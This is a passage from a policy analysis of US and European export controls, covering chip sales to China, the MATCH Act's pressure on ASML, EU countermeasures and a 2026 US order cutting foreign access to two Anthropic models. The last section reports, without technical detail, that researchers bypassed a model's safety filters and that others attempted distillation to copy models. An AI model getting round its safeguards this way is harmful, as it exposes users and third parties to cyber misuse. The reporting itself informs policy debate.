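The United States reversed its position on several controls, including the affiliates rule. In July 2025, three months after restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, the administration agreed to let sales to China resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December the administration allowed sales of the H200 for a 25% fee.

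In January 2026, BIS put the H200 decision into its rules, replacing a presumption of denial with a review of each application. The change limited the volume for China to half of what the seller supplied to American customers and required tests in the United States before shipment. The tests also make the fee easier to collect, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a 25% import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

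Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will remain dependent on American technology, and that a ban mostly helps Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative. This is a serious argument, but it reverses the earlier one. If computing power could tilt the military balance in 2023, selling China more of it makes sense only if China would soon have comparable chips anyway, or if China's dependence gives Washington control that it is willing to use.

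Under the truce of 30 October 2025, which covered more than chips, China suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, though the ban still applies to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Once the United States had traded the affiliates rule for access to minerals, China had reason to treat other American controls as negotiable too.

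American policy then tightened again. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. European officials trying to anticipate American policy may therefore need to speak to those two bodies rather than the Bureau.

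The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had already shown the risk of copying American controls. Since the H200 decision, a European minister who restricts a company's sales also has to consider that an American competitor may win the business under a new deal. The partners would have to coordinate how they drop controls as well as how they adopt them. Washington could, for example, promise to consult allies before offering to lift a shared restriction in trade talks with Beijing.

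American negotiators would probably resist such a promise because it would weaken their bargaining position. European manufacturers also gained from the flexibility to bargain over controls in 2025, when the truce spared them China's October controls. But if Washington wants to keep its controls available for bargaining, it has a weaker case for insisting that allies match them for security reasons.

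### Chinese AI models as a danger and as a second supplier

American and European aims differ most clearly over Chinese AI. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026), Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, calls Europe's China policy "fundamentally defensive". He argues that Europeans have become more hostile to Chinese trade practices because subsidised exports threaten their industries and China dominates important supply chains. The EU's trade deficit with China has reached €400 billion, according to the European Parliament. But European governments have no comparable interest in weakening China's AI sector, and Reiners thinks the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with closed American laboratories.

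A European company that uses a closed American model pays the developer's price and can lose access whenever the developer or the US government decides to cut it off. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so the company can run and adapt those models on its own computers. Even if it prefers the American model, having an alternative helps it bargain.

In Washington, the Republican chairs of two House committees take the opposite view of such models. Their report of 20 November 2026, described by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs see a growing security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to bar the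 Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

The warning about removal is an argument about dependence, much like the Commission's case on rare earths. The argument is weaker for models, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it even if China stops all further releases, while a factory needs new magnets to keep producing. Other dangers remain, such as hidden flaws the developer built in, or reliance on China for every improved version.

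A European security official could accept most of the chairs' remedy. Keeping Chinese models out of power grids and defence contracts is a limited precaution, and the EU already discusses similar limits for Chinese telecoms equipment. The disagreement is over whether the West should also try to prevent Chinese developers from building good models. Many Americans see this as the purpose of the chip controls, but if the controls succeeded, a European company with no leading model of its own would have fewer suppliers.

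### De-risking from the United States

The definition of de-risking also covers countries other than China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, which puts American suppliers above the Commission's 60% mark. The Commission's December 2025 paper named no American company, but the risks it listed included reliance on a single cloud provider, "kill switches" in digital services and foreign export controls on European products. The Commission also planned to review the Blocking Statute, a law that protects European companies from certain foreign sanctions, to deter other countries from applying their sanctions in Europe.

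European distrust had already been growing. In *Europe Wants to Wean Itself Off U.S. Tech* (2026), Tom Uren traces it to the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions. Microsoft has denied cutting off the court as a whole. Trump has also talked of annexing Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an EU member. French officials are replacing Microsoft Teams and Zoom, and Windows where they can.

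In June 2026 the Commission proposed its Tech Sovereignty Package. Its open-source strategy would change public procurement rules and fund software that no single company controls. The package also includes a second Chips Act, meant to attract investment and speed up permits, and a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Up to five "AI gigafactories" would hold 100,000 advanced chips each. In the same month, the US export order on Anthropic's models gave Europeans direct experience of the risk of depending on US technology.

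Uren considers the open-source strategy the most useful part. He expects the chip measures to make no noticeable difference, since Europe supplies less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and every large economy is subsidising its own industry. He also doubts that the data centres will get enough electricity. The chips in the gigafactories will almost certainly be American designs, so Europe would own the buildings and control the data but still depend on Washington for replacements.

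Europe's dependence on the United States differs from its dependence on China because the United States helps defend Europe and needs ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics, so a serious break would hurt both sides. European governments also have limited money, and what they spend on replacing American cloud services cannot pay for a magnet factory. But the Commission's indicators measure how concentrated a supply is and whether a government has used it as a weapon, regardless of whether the supplier is an ally. An EU official who applies them consistently therefore has to count American suppliers too.

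### Minerals as a shared interest

Cooperation is easier where both partners are buyers. Sullivan said in 2023 that the United States produced 4% of the lithium and none of the nickel or graphite needed to meet demand for electric cars, and that China processed more than 80% of critical minerals. The United States was therefore exposed to the same suppliers as the EU.

On 4 February 2026 the United States, the European Union and Japan issued a joint statement, *Advancing Economic Security* (2026). The United States and the EU committed to conclude a memorandum within 30 days on supporting mining, refining and recycling projects and on sharing information about stockpiles. All three also agreed to explore a wider trade arrangement, which could include minimum prices enforced at the border, subsidies to cover a price gap, and offtake agreements, in which a buyer agrees in advance to buy a project's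 output.

Minimum prices protect new suppliers from being undercut. If a company opens a rare-earth refinery in France, Chinese producers can cut their prices until it closes and then raise them again, so investors stay away. A guaranteed price makes the refinery viable. It works better across three large markets than in one, because a manufacturer that moved from Germany to the United States would find no cheaper Chinese supply there.

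This plan does not require any European exporter to give up a Chinese customer, unlike an American chip control, which would require ASML to do so. But minimum prices would raise costs for makers of cars and wind turbines, who would then compete in other markets with Chinese companies that buy the same metals for less. The partners may also compete for the same few mines outside China, and the statement does not settle who would get the output in a shortage.

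## Controls that reach into an ally's territory: the dispute over chipmaking machines

The minerals plan needs every partner's consent. Without it, Washington can turn to extraterritorial control, which means applying its own rules to exports from another country. The first major test of this method between the transatlantic allies came in 1982, over a gas pipeline.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

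The Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. European companies had contracts for pipe and compressor stations, and European banks were lending the money. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would earn Moscow hard currency and make western Europe dependent on it. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, the administration barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying turbine rotors, but a French company could make the same rotors under a General Electric licence.

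On 18 June 1982 Reagan closed that route by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even if they had signed their contracts before the ban.

European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from obeying the American order. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, while West Germany and Italy encouraged their manufacturers to honour their contracts. The European Community protested that the ban broke international law. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver seismic equipment it had withheld. The court found that American ownership did not give the United States jurisdiction over a company incorporated in the Netherlands.

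Washington cut Dresser France and several other companies off from American oil and gas technology. European leaders pointed out that it was punishing allied companies while American farmers went on selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, citing an allied agreement to study energy alternatives, sign no new Soviet gas contracts in the meantime and strengthen CoCom. France denied joining any such agreement. Siberian gas reached western Europe through the new pipeline in 1984.

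The Europeans won because their companies could fill the orders with parts they already had or could make themselves. ASML is in a weaker position because it needs light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer. Although the Dutch government could order ASML to ship a lithography machine, it could not make Cymer keep exporting the light sources from California.

### How the Dutch controls on ASML grew

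In 2019 the Netherlands let the export licence for a single EUV machine lapse. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking tools and began pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and that September the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards. Immersion machines print finer lines than other DUV models because a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image.

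BIS went further in October 2023, claiming jurisdiction over two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for certain advanced Chinese factories. It did this by setting the threshold for American content at zero, so that any American content was enough. The Dutch government took back the export decisions for both models in September 2024 by adding them to its own control list.

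| Dutch step | What it covered | Cost to ASML |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EUV machines | A $150 million order, and later sales of EUV machines to China |
| September 2023 | NXT:2000i and newer immersion DUV models | In early 2024 ASML expected to lose 10–15% of its China sales of the year before |
| September 2024 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | ASML expected no effect on its forecasts |
| April 2025 | Certain measuring and inspection equipment | ASML expected no further effect |

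ASML's revenue from China grew despite the loss expected from the Dutch controls. Its annual reports put that revenue at €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. The controls changed what China bought from ASML, but Chinese factories bought large numbers of the machines they could still get, partly because they expected tighter rules.

### How much of ASML's revenue comes from China

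CSIS puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 27% for 2025, while Reiners puts it at about a fifth, mostly because the two figures describe different years. ASML reported that China accounted for 33% of its 2025 machine sales, or roughly €8 billion of €24.5 billion. Total revenue also includes servicing and upgrades, so applying that percentage to total revenue would overstate China's share. CSIS may have taken its 27% from ASML's machine sales in the first two quarters of 2025, when China's share was 27% in each quarter, before Chinese purchases rose.

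In January, ASML forecast that China's share would fall to about 20% in 2026. In November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 gave the same figure for that year in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

Estimates of what new American restrictions could cost ASML are lower than its recent sales in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion was at risk. The investment research company Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion, according to ABC News, but added that demand was so strong that ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere.

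### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would turn what BIS did with the two older ASML models into general policy. The original bill would have banned DUV exports to the whole of China, restricted five Chinese companies by name and given allies 150 days to follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Many press reports still quote the 150 days, but in April the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the original text with the version in U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

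Within 90 days of the act becoming law, the head of BIS and the Secretary of State would have to list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines or components that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others. Some items would go on the list whatever the review finds, including every chipmaking tool for which the United States or an ally already presumes it will refuse a licence. The clause also uses an American entry for DUV machines but drops one of its technical limits, so that it covers more models. Officials would also have to consider optics and lasers, which could affect Zeiss and Trumpf.

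Exporting listed equipment anywhere in those countries would require a licence, which officials would refuse by default. There is an exception for existing factories owned by companies from other countries, such as the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

A second list would cover advanced chip plants in countries of concern, certain plants of the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese manufacturers of chipmaking equipment. For these buyers, the restriction would extend beyond chokepoint machines to any item that BIS can bring under American jurisdiction, including foreign products that contain any amount of controlled American content or a chip made with American tools.

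The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and remote advice. Reiners expects the act to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. The text is slightly less strict, since it requires a licence for servicing rather than banning it. But officials would have to certify to Congress that they and their allies judge all servicing applications by the same standard, and a government that wants to cut off support to a factory could refuse the applications.

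Allies would have 240 days to adopt these controls, or others with "the same practical effect". The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy agreed and the ally was taking verifiable steps. If the ally still missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to exports from that country, for example by restricting the use of American components or by withdrawing the exemption that Dutch and Japanese equipment now has from the foreign direct product rule.

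The bill creates no new penalty. BIS would write to the heads of the affected companies to remind them of the existing ones: prison, fines and the loss of American parts, which is the most dangerous for ASML.

Officials could lift the American controls if an ally adopted matching ones. They would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own, including through lenient licensing. The act would expire after five years.

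### Where the bill stands in Congress

The bill has bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. In July a stronger version became part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office.

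Until November, Reiners thought the MATCH Act was unlikely to pass. That month, a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters' position. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

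On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes the act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Within hours, the Senate introduced a different defence bill. By the next morning it was unclear how the chambers would reconcile the two bills (Political Wire, *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels*, 2026).

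The MATCH Act is in the House's defence bill but is not law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers it too broad and has said it may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Reiners expects that even if the act passes, the White House will have some discretion over how strictly to enforce it.

### The case for the bill

Supporters of the controls point to China's dependence on foreign machines. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstates this dependence when he argues that China cannot make its own chips without them, since SMIC has made seven-nanometre chips on machines it already owned. But CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography companies meet only about 1% of the country's needs, so Chinese factories cannot expand much without buying machines abroad.

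Supporters of the bill also argue that allies sell China what American companies may not. The Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy group that endorses the bill, claims that the Netherlands and Japan have no matching restrictions. Both have had controls on chipmaking equipment since 2023, so the gap is narrower than that. The Dutch government can license a DUV machine for a Chinese factory that makes ordinary chips, whereas the bill would make refusal the default anywhere in China. The rules on servicing also differ, because Dutch engineers can often support advanced Chinese factories, which American citizens may not do.

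Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, the bill's main sponsors in the Senate, also made a commercial version of this argument, presenting the bill as a way to "level the global playing field" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). This makes sense for etching and deposition tools, where Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan. It makes little sense for ASML, because no American company sells a comparable lithography machine. American toolmakers also have not left the Chinese market. A House committee found in October 2025 that Chinese customers had bought about $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the world's five largest suppliers, three of which are American.

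Supporters also believe that allies will not act without a deadline. The Dutch restrictions of 2019 and 2023 partly support this view, since both followed American pressure. But the Dutch agreed to them in talks, with no statute threatening their companies, and they took control of exports of the two older models once doing so gave them back the decision over those exports. A deadline might speed up such an agreement, but it might also make the agreement harder to defend in the Dutch parliament, whose members have already urged their government to resist.

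Supporters of the controls argue that fewer machines will mean a weaker Chinese army. A factory that cannot buy or repair lithography machines will make fewer advanced chips, and some of the lost chips might have gone to the armed forces. The size of the military effect is uncertain, because an army needs far fewer chips than a phone industry and could get priority when supply is short.

### The case against it

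Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the act "extremely ill-advised" and insists that Europeans must decide their own economic future. The sovereignty objection is that a company in Veldhoven answers to Dutch law, and European governments made the same kind of argument in 1982. An American supporter can reply that nobody has a right to American components and that Washington may attach conditions to them. That reply is persuasive for the light source of an EUV machine, but much less so for a tool that falls under American rules because it contains one ordinary chip. Under such a rule, almost no complex machine would remain under its own government's control.

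**Chinese retaliation.** In April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one set of supply chain regulations, which CSIS expects it to use in response to the act. In July Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Reiners thinks China would make an example of the Netherlands to deter other countries from siding with Washington. Dutch companies have already seen how quickly China can retaliate, with rare earths and with Nexperia.

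The bill encourages the Dutch to adopt the controls themselves. If they did, they would regain control of licensing decisions but also take the blame for them. They could then no longer use the excuse that Washington had left them no choice, which Beijing might accept if the law were imposed on them. The Netherlands has so far tried to limit retaliation by acting discreetly, which would be impossible if the United States publicly certified its compliance.

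AI data centres need a lot of memory, and CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory producers, rely heavily on ASML's equipment. If they could not maintain or add machines, world supply would fall and buyers everywhere would pay more. The exemption for foreign-owned factories limits this danger by letting Samsung and SK Hynix keep their Chinese plants running. Supporters of the controls could add that de-risking is meant to prevent growing reliance on companies like CXMT and YMTC. That is a fair long-term argument, but memory is already in short supply, and new factories elsewhere take years to build.

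ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese machines. A chip factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an inferior domestic machine. Once it has no alternative, it buys from Chinese toolmakers and helps them find and fix faults. CSIS therefore recommends exporting more to China to preserve Western leverage.

China's policy weakens the case for that recommendation. In December 2025 Beijing told factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, so it will try to replace ASML whether or not Congress acts. The MATCH Act would also slow Chinese toolmakers directly, by denying them foreign components. Under the Act, China would most likely lose capacity in the next few years and have a larger equipment industry later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the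 following decade, and the two sides disagree more about that than about lithography.

ASML also worries that the act would have knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to Boero (2026) in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act*. Its own loss of sales is a weaker argument against the act, at least while other customers are waiting for machines.

### How little the bill has to do with catastrophic misuse

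The bill opens with six statements of its purpose. The first is about AI "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". Another is about Military-Civil Fusion, China's policy of using civilian companies to strengthen its armed forces. The last lists a level playing field among the aims of cooperation with allies. None of the six mentions terrorism, biological weapons or cyber attacks.

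Commercial rivalry also shapes the operative clauses. The Commerce Secretary may not use the 60-day extension in a way that harms American companies' technological leadership relative to allied companies. Another clause specifies that the act does not direct officials to adopt American controls stricter in practice than those of allies.

The bill targets a rival state and includes protection for American industry, and European governments are entitled to judge it on those terms. A supporter could argue that it would also reduce misuse, because fewer Chinese chips would mean weaker Chinese AI models for terrorists to download. Congress did not put that argument in the text, and it is weak because small groups can already download published models.

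### The ministers' meeting of 30 November 2026

The Netherlands took its objections to a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays a Politico report. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who joined by video. Germany has a direct interest, and the German optics company Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies.

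After the meeting the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination on an equal footing. He also said that European export controls were effective and that there was no leakage.

Nobody has shown publicly that a complete EUV machine has reached China, so the ban on exporting them, the most important control, appears to have held. But member states find breaches of their dual-use rules, and knowledge is harder to contain than machines. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. In December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype could generate EUV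 light but had not yet produced working chips.

Šefčovič's claim would be easier to defend if he meant that European controls leak no more than American ones, because smugglers have taken many Nvidia chips to China. Much of what members of Congress call a gap is legal trade in machines that the Dutch government has chosen to allow. The MATCH Act would stop that trade but would do little about engineers who change employers.

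### Why the EU's two defensive laws have done so little

The EU has a law for this kind of dispute, the Blocking Statute of 1996, which is a European version of the law Britain used in the pipeline affair. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for damages the laws cause them. The EU adopted it against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

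The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. ASML would then break EU law if it refused a Chinese order because of the act, and American law if it accepted. Companies in this position have generally feared Washington more. The French oil company Total left Iran in 2018 despite the statute, because it could not risk losing access to American banks. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the ban on compliance binds companies even when no American authority has given them a specific order. But it held that courts must consider whether enforcing the ban would cause a company disproportionate losses. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American law, and ASML would have a strong case, since it could lose its supply of American parts if it obeyed the statute.

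The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, puts the burden on governments instead. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, because it gives the Netherlands a deadline for changing its export rules and threatens Dutch exports if the deadline is missed. In response, the EU could impose tariffs, restrict American companies' access to public contracts and financial markets, or limit their intellectual property rights.

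The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council then has about eight weeks to decide whether coercion exists. If Brussels began on the day the act became law, these steps would take about 180 of the 240 days before formal talks with Washington started. A Council finding of coercion also needs the votes of at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and its five supporters are only six states, with about 45% of the population. Other governments may care more about American weapons, gas or tariffs than about ASML.

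The EU has never triggered the instrument. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries over Greenland, and France called for its use, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. Supporters of the instrument see its main value as deterrence, which works only if Washington believes the EU would use it. The EU's most painful countermeasure would be to withhold ASML's machines from American chip factories. ASML would then lose American customers, on top of the Chinese customers the EU was trying to help it keep.

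## Whether access to an AI model is an export: the order of June 2026

Customs officers can stop ASML's chipmaking machines at the border, but most customers of an AI company receive only answers sent over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department still used export law to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

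### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version. When its filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

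US officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It risked criminal and civil penalties if it provided them without one. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off worldwide that evening but kept its other models available.

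On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use, to find and repair security problems, and to work on standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

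Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not return to foreign partners at the same time, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it to them. The company said it was still coordinating wider access with the government, so the government seems to have kept some informal control after its legal control ended.

### Two accounts of the danger

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and issued the order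 as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could reproduce that demonstration.

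The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious this bypass was, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The government has published neither the Amazon report nor its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such evaluations. According to Anthropic, researchers from that office tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

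Even strong safeguards can be too weak for a very capable model. Anthropic concedes that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses. At the launch, it disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress, in a short test, towards a bypass that would work across many kinds of request. An official could therefore reasonably worry about the next bypass, even if the first one was harmless.

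Anthropic quickly trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If the company had refused to attempt this before 12 June, as Sacks claims, the government had some reason to compel it. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking when his department had first raised the problem and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

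Some people suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But OpenAI was under pressure too. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), it limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June, reportedly at the government's request.

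### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

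The first ground is much narrower than the order. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd because a rule about a few countries' intelligence services became a ban on all foreigners. Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give the stated risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

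A defender of the order could point out that a ban limited to listed countries would not stop a Chinese intelligence officer from opening an account through Denmark. Checking who is behind an account is a better response to that risk than barring the Danish government.

The second ground raises a procedural problem. The four House members pointed out that the same section of the act requires the government to consult across departments and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology, and they asked whether the Commerce Department had done this. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications.

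Kessler's answer fits the first ground, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) confirms that BIS has regularly used such letters for chip sales to China. His answer does not explain how the department could use the emerging-technology power without the steps the House members described. It also means that other departments would have scrutinised a single foreign customer's licence application more than the order that cut off every foreign customer.

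### What counts as a release

A deemed export requires a release of controlled technology, so Lutnick's order depended on whether using a model counts as receiving its technology.

Suppose the security team at a hospital in Lyon asks Fable 5 to explain a piece of code. The question goes to a server, where the model produces an answer. The team receives that answer but never the model's weights, design or source code.

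BIS has generally looked for a transfer of the technology itself. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling an exchange with Fable a release would be "a considerable stretch".

The rules on cloud computing support the same conclusion. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, provided that the customer received no technology or source code. Companies built their businesses on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.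 The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have wanted to control:

| Target of the control | Who would need a licence | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Certain dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Lutnick named no such answers |
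| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use as a service |

Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

Export controls might instead apply to a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model gives someone usable instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be technology and need its own export licence. This argument avoids the dispute over whether anything is released, because the user clearly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the order covered the models as a whole and did not mention any controlled item that the answers could help to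 build.

An order based on dangerous answers would also have required Anthropic to block only those answers, which Fable 5's filters were already meant to block. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if the filters did not work, so the legal dispute depends on the factual dispute over whether they did.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". The assessments differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and could not yet see how little reasoning it contained.

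### Whether copying by distillation changes the answer

The government's best argument for treating use as release is based on distillation. A developer can send a model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, although the weights never leave the original developer's servers. Anthropic itself has warned about this and reports finding large-scale attempts to copy its models. The government's argument is that if a model can be copied from enough of its answers, then access to the answers is access to the technology.

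The Harvard essay replies by comparing a model's answers to the object code of older software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs but people can hardly understand. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, though this is slow and difficult. The export rules still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a model's answers into one.

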